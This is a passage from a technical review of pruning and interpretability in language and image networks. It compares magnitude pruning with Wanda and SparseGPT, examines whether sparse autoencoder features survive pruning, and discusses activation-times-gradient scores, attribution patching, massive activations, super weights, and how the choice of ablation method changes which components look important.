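Within a column, all three scores remove the same weights, because the weights share an input and differ only in size. Magnitude pruning within columns gives a perplexity of 8.86 without calibration data, which closes about 84% of the gap between ordinary magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude therefore ranks weights on the same input fairly well, and most of its failure comes from comparing weights on different inputs.

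The three methods also remove mostly the same weights. *All-in-One* (2026) compared their masks in layer 14 of two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Wanda or SparseGPT also removed 91–94% of the weights that magnitude pruning removed, and the rank correlations between magnitude and the other two scores were 0.91 to 0.96. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, since two random masks at 50% sparsity share about half of their removed weights.

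Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity and tested it on general language ability, common sense, coding and mathematics. The model kept an average of 9.5% of its original performance with magnitude pruning and 34.0% with Wanda. If the two methods' masks overlapped about as much there as in *All-in-One*, a small share of the weights made most of the difference. A high rank correlation with a better score is therefore weak evidence that a score that takes less compute is good enough, because the few components the two scores rank differently may be the ones that matter most.

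### Three approximations of the same error

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, describe magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT as three approximations of one quantity, which they call perturbation energy. This is the average squared change in a layer's output:

ε² = E‖ΔW x‖² = tr(ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ)

Here ΔW is the change in the weights, E is the average over inputs x, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Σ is the average of xxᵀ, sometimes loosely called the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its diagonal holds the mean square of each input, and its other entries show which inputs tend to be large together.

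Magnitude pruning minimises ε² with Σ replaced by the identity matrix, as if all inputs were equally large and unrelated. Wanda uses only the diagonal of Σ, so it accounts for differences in input size but not for relationships between inputs. SparseGPT uses all of Σ but finds only an approximate solution.

Gupte and colleagues measured ε² in gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, at 50% sparsity. In the first nine layers, it averaged 57.4 with magnitude pruning, 31.9 with Wanda and 26.7 with SparseGPT. In the middle nine layers, the figures were 47.1, 21.2 and 20.7. Wanda achieved 83% of SparseGPT's improvement over magnitude pruning in the early layers and 98% in the middle ones, so accounting for the size of the inputs matters much more here than accounting for relationships between them.

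### Do existing sparse autoencoders still work?

Researchers often train SAEs on a model that someone later prunes. Gupte and colleagues proved an upper bound on an SAE's error in reconstructing the pruned model's activations, and this bound grows with ε². They then took SAEs trained on the original gemma-2-2b and tested them on pruned versions of the model.

Two of their tests ablate SAE features. The first checks whether removing the features for an irrelevant cue, such as gender, stops a profession classifier from relying on that cue. The second checks whether removing the features for one concept affects only that concept. The table gives averages over all 26 layers, and higher scores are better.

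| Measure | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance explained | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Removing an irrelevant cue | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| Affecting one concept only | 0.0450 | 0.0131 | 0.0330 | 0.0325 |

Magnitude pruning caused damage that was clear in the ablation tests but largely undetected by a more general measure. For the general measure, Gupte and colleagues replaced the activations in the middle layers with the SAE's reconstruction and scored how well this preserved the model's predictions. Pruning reduced that score only from 0.989 to 0.964, but in the ablation tests it reduced the score for affecting one concept by 79%.

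The paper states that magnitude did worst on every measure in every layer, but its detailed results include exceptions. In layers 22 and 23, for example, magnitude pruning gave the best score for removing an irrelevant cue, better than the unpruned model's. On Mistral 7B, magnitude pruning left the average score on that test unchanged but more than halved the score for affecting one concept.

Perturbation energy doesn't fully predict how well an SAE works, either. SparseGPT had the lower ε², and the model pruned with it was better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 141 compared with 212 for Wanda. But Wanda did better on eight of the nine measures averaged over gemma-2-2b's layers. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only an upper limit.

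The SAEs in the middle layers degraded most, even though ε² was lowest there. Gupte and colleagues think the damage accumulates as errors from earlier layers pass through the residual stream. They therefore tried removing 20% of the weights in the first layer, rising to 60% by the middle of the model, while keeping average sparsity at 50%. Perplexity fell to 148 with Wanda and 98 with SparseGPT. A score computed one layer at a time can't reveal such differences between layers.

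### Which features survive?

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new SAEs on pruned models and looked for the original model's features in them. Magnitude pruning could still fail badly in their models, which were much smaller than those in which Dettmers and colleagues found outlier dimensions. At 50% sparsity, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B rose from 17.7 to 2,583 with magnitude pruning and to 53.1 with Wanda.

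The paper describes Wanda as consistently better, but its results for Gemma 3 1B show the opposite at moderate sparsity:

| Sparsity of Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 |
| 30% | 333 | 822 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| 50% | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

At 20% sparsity, Wanda preserved 84% of this model's features and magnitude pruning preserved 73%, even though the Wanda model's perplexity was three times as high. Borobia and colleagues counted a feature as preserved if it and a feature of the new SAE were each other's closest match and pointed in similar directions. At 50% sparsity, the Wanda model had a perplexity of 34,020 and no longer worked, but an existing SAE still explained 97.6% of the variance in its activations.

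Features that were active on few inputs survived pruning much better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B at 30% sparsity with magnitude pruning, 76% of the rarest fifth survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. The pattern held in nearly all of the 17 conditions. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disrupt them.

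Some rare features may also have matched because the SAEs of the pruned and unpruned models had the same random starting values. Rare features receive fewer updates during training, so both SAEs may have left them close to where they started. The shared starting values probably explain why these SAEs matched far better than SAEs trained on the same model from different starting values, which had fewer than 4% of their features in common by this measure.

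Borobia and colleagues also tested whether surviving features affect the model's predictions more. They ablated the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the predictions changed. The two groups' average changes differed by at most 1.2%, so a feature's survival didn't predict how much removing it would change the predictions.

This is weak evidence that the two groups are equally important. To ablate a feature, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the predictions with the original model's. The reconstruction introduces errors, since the SAEs for the unpruned Gemma 3 1B left 37% of the variance unexplained. Those errors affect every ablation and could hide real differences between features. Subtracting the effect of inserting the complete reconstruction would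 show whether they do.

### The calibration data affects which weights look important

Frantar and Alistarh calibrated their method on 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages, and so did Sun and colleagues. When Xu and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on C4, Llama-3.1-8B at 60% sparsity kept 61% of its general language ability but only 0.4% of its coding ability. When they used an equal mix of general, commonsense, coding and mathematical text instead, the model kept 60% of its general language ability and 52% of its coding ability.

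The usual tests would not have shown this, because average accuracy on two commonsense benchmarks varied by less than three percentage points across four sets of calibration data. The choice of calibration data also mattered less at low sparsity. At 30% sparsity, the model kept on average 93% of its performance with C4 and 98% with the mixed text.

Wanda was less sensitive than SparseGPT to the choice of calibration data. Switching from C4 to the mixed text raised the coding ability it preserved from 1.3% to only 14.7%. Wanda also needs less data. Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.66 on LLaMA 7B with one passage, compared with 7.26 with 128. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Wanda estimates 4,096 input sizes, while SparseGPT estimates about 8.4 million products of pairs of inputs. Those products let SparseGPT preserve more of what the calibration data covers, but they also make the choice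 of data more important.

A weight that the model uses mainly for code can look unimportant when its importance is measured on ordinary web pages. Any importance score that averages over a dataset has the same problem, including scores for attention heads and SAE features.

### What gradients of the whole model's loss add

Wanda and SparseGPT treat all errors in a layer's output as equally harmful. But the rest of the model may depend heavily on one neuron and hardly at all on another. *F-WANDA* (2026) accounts for this with a single backward pass through the whole model. At 50% sparsity, its pruned LLaMA-2 7B scored 1.6 percentage points higher than Wanda's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 13B version scored 1.4 points higher. The method took 2.4 times as long as Wanda but was faster than SparseGPT. These results come from single runs, so differences this small may partly be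 noise.

*F-WANDA* also used the 2:4 pattern, in which two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. This fixes how many weights each neuron keeps, and the method then gives exactly the same result as Wanda. The gradients must therefore affect only how many weights each neuron keeps, not which of its weights rank highest. This is roughly the information in Le Cun and colleagues' factor c, which Wanda leaves out.

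*Wanda++* (Yang et al., 2025) uses gradients from one transformer block at a time and reports perplexities up to 32% lower than Wanda's. The method also adjusts the weights to reduce the error in each block's output, so the gradients may account for only part of the improvement.

Gradients can also be a poor measure of importance. In *PALS* (2026), using gradient-based scores to decide how much to prune each layer worked worse than deciding at random. Using the distribution of each layer's activations instead lowered LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96 at 50% sparsity, but didn't help Mistral 7B. Sun and colleagues had already reached 6.42 on the same LLaMA model at the same sparsity, so the improvement may not carry over to a stronger baseline.

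In *LLMs can Compress LLMs*, Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) gave a language model Wanda scores and gradients for each layer and let it decide which layers to prune further. At about 43% sparsity, Qwen3-8B scored 56.7% on MMLU, compared with 77.4% before pruning and 36.3% for the better of two magnitude baselines. They didn't compare their method with Wanda or SparseGPT, so the result doesn't show whether the gradients or the language model's decisions helped.

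### The strongest recent methods

Among methods that prune in one step, *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports some of the best results. Its three methods are designed to preserve the differences between outputs. In a linear layer, an input that never changes adds nothing to these differences, however large it is. One of the methods, Whisper, adjusts the surviving weights and takes about as long to run as SparseGPT. It outperformed SparseGPT on the LLaMA-2 models at every sparsity tested from 50% to 75%, with the largest gains at the highest sparsities. Another, Wisp+, performed best among the methods that leave the surviving weights unchanged.

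Other recent methods build on SparseGPT and Wanda. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT prunes weights. This order can matter because SparseGPT compensates for each pruned weight by adjusting only the weights to its right, and the last columns have few of those. *ROSE* also describes OATS, which aims to preserve the outlier dimensions by replacing each weight matrix with the sum of a sparse matrix and a low-rank one. A low-rank matrix can be stored using far fewer numbers.

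Retraining still helps at very high sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) cites a comparison on image networks and a small language model in which pruning in one step worked better at low sparsity, while alternating between pruning and retraining worked better at high sparsity. With a fixed amount of retraining, alternating became the better method at about 80% sparsity.

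## Does a large activation mean a large effect?

A large activation has a large effect only if the network's output is sensitive to it. A small change to an activation affects the output by roughly the size of the change times the gradient, which the activation's size doesn't measure. This helps explain why strong responses and high attention weights have often been poor guides to what happens when researchers remove neurons or attention heads. The largest activations in language models are the hardest to judge, because their importance depends on how we remove them. Setting a handful of them to zero destroys the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages changes almost nothing.

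### The change times the gradient

Let a be one activation on one input, and let y be the loss or any other output we want to explain. If g is the gradient of y with respect to a, then replacing a with a new value a′ changes y by approximately

Δy ≈ (a′ − a) × g

Multiplying an activation by its gradient estimates how much the output would change if the activation were set to zero. This product is the first term of the Taylor series that Le Cun and colleagues applied to weights. Suppose one activation is 50 and has a gradient of 0.001, while another is 2 and has a gradient of 0.1. Setting the first to zero changes the output by about 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, and setting the second to zero changes it by about 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so the smaller activation has about four times the effect.

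The larger activation is 25 times the size of the other, so magnitude would rank the pair correctly if the larger activation's gradient were more than 1/25 of the other's. Here it is only 1/100, so magnitude ranks them wrongly. Magnitude ranks activations well when their gradients are similar, or when larger activations tend to have larger gradients. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change the product of activation and gradient, because the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows.

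Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues used this rule to prune image networks in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. Pruning a neuron sets its activation to zero, so its activation changes by −a and the estimated effect is the absolute value of a × g. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations for different positions in the image. For each example, they averaged a × g over the grid and took the absolute value. They then averaged the results over the examples.

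The order of these last two steps matters. A neuron's a × g equals the sum of each outgoing weight times its gradient. At a minimum of the training loss, every weight's gradient averages to zero over the training examples, so a × g does too, however important the neuron is. On a single example, a × g usually isn't zero. If its values follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the score measures how much the neuron's estimated effect on the loss varies between examples.

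Interpretability researchers use the same rule to approximate activation patching. In activation patching, they run a model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copy a single activation from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The output to explain is the difference between the model's scores for the two names.

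Attribution patching estimates the effect of copying each activation from the original run into the corrupted run. It subtracts the activation's value on the corrupted prompt from its value on the original prompt, then multiplies the difference by the gradient on the corrupted prompt. If the original value were replaced with zero, this would be Molchanov and colleagues' estimate before they take the absolute value.

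The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching gave good estimates for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. Its estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first feed-forward layer, the part of the first transformer layer that processes each position separately. Replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and gradients give reliable estimates only for small ones. Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real patching. Kramár and colleagues found that it performed significantly better than the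 other fast approximations they tested. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy use it to find the circuit for a task by pruning the model's least important connections.

### Comparing activation size with measured effects

Molchanov and colleagues also tested how well different scores predict the effect of removal. They removed each feature map in turn, measured the absolute change in loss, and compared the resulting ranking with each score's ranking. The table gives rank correlations within layers.

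| Network and task | Weight size | Average activation | Optimal Brain Damage | Activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flower species | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, bird species | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flower species | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, bird species | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Average activation was a fairly good guide in the first four rows but almost useless in the last. Weight size showed the opposite pattern. The first four rows cover fine-tuned networks, whose weight sizes mostly reflect their earlier training on ImageNet. Activations on flower pictures at least show which filters respond to flowers. The last row covers a single network, so it doesn't show that activation size always fails on a network's original task.

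Within layers, multiplying by the gradient gave the best or joint best correlation in every row. When the researchers ranked feature maps from all layers together, its correlation for VGG-16 on flowers fell to 0.02, compared with 0.53 for average activation. Dividing each score by the overall size of the scores in its layer raised the correlation to 0.70. One likely reason for the low correlation is that the researchers averaged a × g over each feature map, while the first-order rule uses the sum. The first feature maps in VGG-16 have 256 times as many positions as the last ones, so averaging understates the effect of the first ones.

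*A Taxonomy of Channel Pruning Signals in CNNs* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2019) compared 396 pruning scores on five image networks by measuring how many weights each could remove, with retraining, before accuracy fell by more than 1%. On all five networks, the score that removed the most weights used gradients. On one network, NIN, the best gradient-based score removed 51.7% of the weights, compared with 37.6% for the best score based on weights alone and 28.0% for the best based on activations alone. Activations did worse than weights on three of the five networks. Most of the 396 scores used gradients, so that group had more chances to include the best score.

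### Neurons that respond to one class

Researchers often try to understand a network by looking for neurons that respond strongly to one kind of input, such as pictures of cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such neurons more than on others. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

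where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selectivity is a ratio, so rescaling the neuron doesn't change it.

They set each neuron or feature map to zero and measured the loss on test data. In a network trained on MNIST digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity was unrelated to damage in the later layers. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective feature maps did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when they replaced selectivity with mutual information, which is also high for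 neurons that carry information about several classes.

Removing one neuron at a time can underestimate the importance of neurons with overlapping functions. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later experiments that removed several units together and suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. The kind of selectivity may matter too. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Leavitt and Morcos, cites Ukita's finding that removing neurons selective for lines at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than removing less selective ones.

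Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problems of ablation by adding a term to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity. They found that lowering it made networks more robust to natural distortions of the input, while raising it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first few passes through the training data. A neuron may therefore have helped the network learn even if the trained network no longer needs it.

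### Attention heads and attention weights

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads one at a time from a transformer that translates English into French. Of the 96 heads in the encoder, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed, and removing 4 of those improved it. With 96 tests at the 1% significance level, we would expect about one significant result by chance.

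Most heads could therefore be removed individually with little harm, but removing many of them together hurt performance. The researchers scored each head by multiplying its output by the gradient and averaging the absolute value over examples, which they note is equivalent to Molchanov and colleagues' score. Removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could delete about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's before performance suffered noticeably. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more. Ranking heads by this score also worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone, much as Evci found that exact individual effects were a poor guide to removing many weights at once.

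Some heads change what they do when another head is missing. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when the experimenter removes a head that normally copies the right name to the output. Removing that head therefore does less damage than we would expect from its usual contribution.

Attention weights raise a similar problem. At each position in a text, an attention head assigns a weight to every position it can read, and these weights add up to one. The head computes a vector from each of those positions and outputs the weighted sum. A high weight on a tiny vector contributes almost nothing to this sum, although many researchers have treated a high weight as a sign that a word matters.

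Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of the weighted vector instead in BERT, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives very high attention weights to [SEP], a marker that separates passages, but its vectors were so short that it generally contributed little. The rank correlation between the attention weight and the vector's length before weighting was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. This fits an earlier finding by Clark and colleagues that changing the attention to [SEP] hardly affected BERT's predictions.

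BERT also reduced the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight. Like Wanda, this method improves on one magnitude by multiplying it by another, but the result is still a magnitude and doesn't show whether later layers use the head's output.

### Activations thousands of times larger than the rest

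*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the largest values in the residual stream. In LLaMA-2 7B, up to four values in a short text were far larger than the others. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The paper defines a massive activation as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median.

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, unlike the outlier dimensions of the previous section, which are large at many. In LLaMA-2 7B, massive activations occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break, always in the same two dimensions of the residual stream. The team found 10 outlier dimensions in this model and 25 in the 13B version, and none of them contained a massive activation.

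In the layer where the massive activations first appear, the researchers then set each one to either zero or its average over 100 texts. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Massive activations | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
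| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no damage, so in this test size predicted the effect of zeroing an activation. But the exact values on a particular text hardly matter, because the model works just as well with the same values on every text.

A massive activation is therefore like a constant in a formula. Suppose the landlord's estimate of a heating bill included a fixed charge of €100 for every flat. Leaving it out would make every estimate wrong by €100, more than the €40 that floor area adds for an 80-square-metre flat. But the charge couldn't explain why one flat costs more to heat than another. Similarly, an activation can be indispensable to a model but carry almost no information about the input.

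The largest value in LLaMA-2 7B varies between texts, with a standard deviation of 141 around an average of 2,557. This variation is small relative to the average but still hundreds of times larger than a typical activation. Normalisation probably explains why it has so little effect. Before each attention or feed-forward step, the model divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its 4,096 entries. At the first token, the two massive activations alone bring the root mean square to about 46. Dividing by it reduces them to about 55 and −32, and reduces an entry of 0.2 to 0.004. If both massive activations grow by 5%, the root mean square also grows by about 5%, so the normalised vector hardly changes.

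Setting massive activations to zero sharply lowers the vector's root mean square. Normalisation divides by this value, so the small entries become much larger, and later layers receive a vector unlike any they normally get at that token. A gradient measured at the original values can fail to reflect this effect, because slightly changing a massive activation changes the normalised vector very little.

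### Why models concentrate attention on one token

Massive activations are closely connected to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive most of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. In LLaMA-2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2. From layer 3 onwards, most attention goes to the tokens that contain them.

An attention head scores each position it can read by comparing that position's key vector with the current position's query vector. It then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total to get the attention weights. Sun and colleagues found that many of the scores were negative, while those for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. This difference can give one token most of the attention. If it scores 1 and a hundred others score −5, it receives about 80%. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations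 through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) explains that the massive activations carry over into these tokens' key vectors, which then give a high score with any query.

The vectors that heads read from the sink tokens were almost the same at every position and on different texts, so most of the attention adds a nearly constant vector to the head's output. One possible reason is that attention weights have to add up to one, so they can't all be small even when no token is relevant to the head. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret BERT's attention to [SEP] in this way.

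To test whether models need massive activations to supply a constant for attention, Sun and colleagues trained GPT-2 with an extra learned key and value in each head that didn't depend on the text. It performed as well as ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. Adding an extra token at the start of the text did not prevent them. This is good evidence that massive activations supply a constant for attention, but the researchers tested only a small model.

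### One weight in billions

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single weight, which they call a super weight, can raise a language model's perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. Super weights lie in the matrix that writes an early feed-forward layer's output to the residual stream. They amplify inputs of ordinary size into a massive activation, which the residual stream carries through the rest of the model. Removing the super weight shrinks this activation and shifts the model's predictions towards common words such as "the".

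Super weights aren't always the largest weights in a model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that deleting the super weights Yu and colleagues had identified greatly increased perplexity in all five models tested, from 9.59 to 42,024 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, for example. Deleting the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect.

The two groups contain different models, so the second result could mean that selecting by size gave the wrong weights or that those models have no super weights. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the OLMo weights were located by size or taken from Yu and colleagues' list. A better way to find super weights is to look for the activations they produce. In each of 1,000 texts, the same nine weights in the smaller OLMo produced the largest activation spikes.

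The paper also shows that training only a model's most important weights can reduce its accuracy. Training only the 4,096 largest weights of the smaller OLMo, which the researchers treated as super weights, lowered accuracy on a science quiz from 61% to 26%, about chance level. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64%.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that massive activations arise in a single layer and that residual connections carry them onwards, across models of different sizes and families. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that one number in such a layer's input, at a position fixed for each model, determines whether a token develops them. When this number passes a certain level, the layer's output grows roughly with its square. The output is then mostly a mixture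 of a few columns of the weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation.

Ranking activations by size would therefore find the huge output but could easily miss the number that controls it. Whole subnetworks can also be this important. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a very small number of experts that are crucial to the model.

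Massive activations also occur in some image transformers, including CLIP and DINOv2, and again setting them to zero hurts performance while setting them to their average does not. One version of DINOv2 has extra tokens called registers, which its designers thought collected information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all the registers in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, and the largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%. Any information the registers collected about individual images was evidently unnecessary for this task.

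### The replacement value changes the ranking

Suppose a network's output is the sum of two activations, A and B. A is 50 on every input, while B is 2 on half of the inputs and 0 on the others. Zero-ablating A changes the output by 50, and zero-ablating B changes it by 1 on average, so A ranks first. Mean-ablation puts B first, because replacing A with its mean of 50 changes nothing, while replacing B with its mean of 1 changes the output by 1 every time. Resample ablation, which replaces an activation with its value on another randomly chosen input, also puts B first.

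Zero-ablation suits pruning because both remove the component entirely. Mean-ablation and resample ablation are better for finding which components carry information about a prompt, because they keep the component's usual level and remove only what varies with the input. LLaMA-2's massive activations are almost the same on every text, so mean-ablating them has little effect. An engineer who relied on that result might delete them without keeping their average as a constant, which would ruin the model. The large effect of zero-ablation might lead an interpretability researcher to look for meaning in these nearly constant values.

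Mean-ablation sometimes does more damage than zero-ablation, and the difference was significant when Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of feature maps from image networks trained on CIFAR-10. ReLU activations are often exactly zero, so later layers regularly receive zeros in normal use, whereas many feature maps fixed at their averages may form a combination that never occurs. A massive activation at the first token is never close to zero, so there zero is the unusual value. In both cases, the more unusual replacement probably did more damage, which is what Li and Janson call spoofing.

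The direction of patching also matters. Nanda describes a model that produces the right answer if either of two components is working. Copying a corrupted activation into one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other still works, so neither looks important. Copying the original activation into either one during a corrupted run restores the answer, so both look important. If the model needs both components, the results reverse.

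Zhang and Nanda (2024) note in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that researchers use many variants of patching and have reached little consensus on which to prefer. Two studies of the same model can therefore rank its components differently even if neither contains a mistake.

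## Do the features that activate most strongly drive the model's behaviour?

An SAE feature can activate strongly and still have little effect on the model's output. If we ablate a feature, the effect depends on both its activation and the output's sensitivity to its direction. If we steer with it, by adding a fixed amount of that direction, its usual activation hardly matters. Researchers tend to choose features by their activations, which often predict the effects of an intervention poorly. Activations are still useful for finding out what a feature responds to, and they help predict the effects of ablation when combined with a measure of sensitivity.

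### How researchers choose features

The most common way to find out what a feature means is to look at the inputs that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They illustrated each feature with examples from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly. For one feature, these were texts about the Golden Gate Bridge. Automated pipelines interpret thousands of features this way by giving each feature's top examples to a language model and asking it for a description.

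Templeton and colleagues distinguish the claim that a feature's concept is present when the feature is active from the claim that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in a matching way. Texts that strongly activate a feature are evidence only about when it is active. Researchers have to intervene on the feature to show that it also influences behaviour.

To find the features behind a behaviour, researchers usually compare activations on prompts where the behaviour occurs and prompts where it doesn't. They may rank features by the difference in average activation, by a correlation or by a statistical test. They may also fit a probe, a simple model that predicts the behaviour from the activations, and pick the features with the largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues point out that for a single feature and a yes-or-no outcome, rescaling converts the difference in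 averages or the correlation into the probe's coefficient. A weakness in one of these measures therefore tends to affect the others.

SAE features have the same rescaling problem as ReLU neurons, because an SAE could halve a feature's activation and double the length of its direction without changing the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the activation by the direction's length, but the result is still a magnitude score.

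### Ablation and steering depend on activation differently

The rule of multiplying a change by the gradient also applies to SAE features. Let z be a feature's activation, d its direction, scaled to length one, and g the gradient with respect to the residual stream, so that d·g is the output's sensitivity to the feature. Zero-ablation removes z units of the direction, while steering adds some chosen amount s, so approximately

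effect of ablation ≈ −z × (d·g)

effect of steering ≈ s × (d·g)

Suppose feature A has an activation of 40 and a sensitivity of 0.01, while feature B has an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.2. A ranks first by activation, but ablating B has 2.5 times the effect of ablating A (about 1 compared with 0.4). The gap is wider for steering, where adding 10 units of B's direction raises the output by about 2, 20 times as much as adding 10 units of A's (about 0.1).

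Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared the effects of features of similar size. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they ablated 100 features per layer whose directions favour a coherent group of output tokens, such as different forms of the word "trust". They paired each with a feature of matching norm that was active at the same position but favoured no such group. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, ablating the token-aligned feature changed the model's score for that feature's main token more than ablating its match did. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched features. The test covered only one output token, so it may have missed other effects of the matched features, but it shows that size alone is a poor guide to a feature's effect on a given output.

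### What observed activations leave open

For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues looked for the features behind such answers with FDFI, a method that scores features by how their activations vary with the model's output and accounts for dependence between features. FDFI selected 39 features for this task, and the researchers zero-ablated the one ranked first and the one ranked 23rd.

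Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised the probability of the right answer to 0.403, so that feature had been making it less likely. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, although this removed a vector four times as long. A single backward pass closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, and it was the only case that met their selection rule, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common the problem is.

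They also prove that observed activations do not, in general, determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose every flat in the landlord's records has ceilings 2.5 metres high. A formula that ignores ceiling height fits the records as well as one that adds €40 for every metre above 2.5. We cannot tell from the records which formula is right, because the height never varies.

The proof applies the same idea to a network. It adds a term to the true relationship between activations and output. This term is zero for every activation in the data but changes along a direction in which the data never vary. Every correlation, probe coefficient and difference in averages therefore stays the same, but the effect of moving along that direction can take any value, positive or negative.

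The data cover very few directions. Guo and colleagues measured effects within groups of prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group had at most 11 prompts, so the differences between their activations span at most 10 dimensions. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions at every position. Almost all of a typical steering change lay outside the directions that the prompts covered.

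The theorem doesn't rule out good predictions from larger datasets, because more varied prompts would cover more directions. It also concerns only what someone could learn from activations and outputs, whereas researchers who have the model can compute the gradient. The theorem shows that predictions from activations aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but only experiments can show how inaccurate they usually are.

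### Three reasons a probe gets an intervention wrong

To compare the two approaches, Guo and colleagues turned the probe into a prediction. A probe's coefficient is the slope of a line fitted to natural prompts, so multiplying it by the average change in activation gives the change in output that the probe implies. The attribution score instead uses the gradient on each prompt, and Guo and colleagues average it over the prompts. They prove that the difference between the two always splits into three terms:

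probe's prediction − attribution score = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

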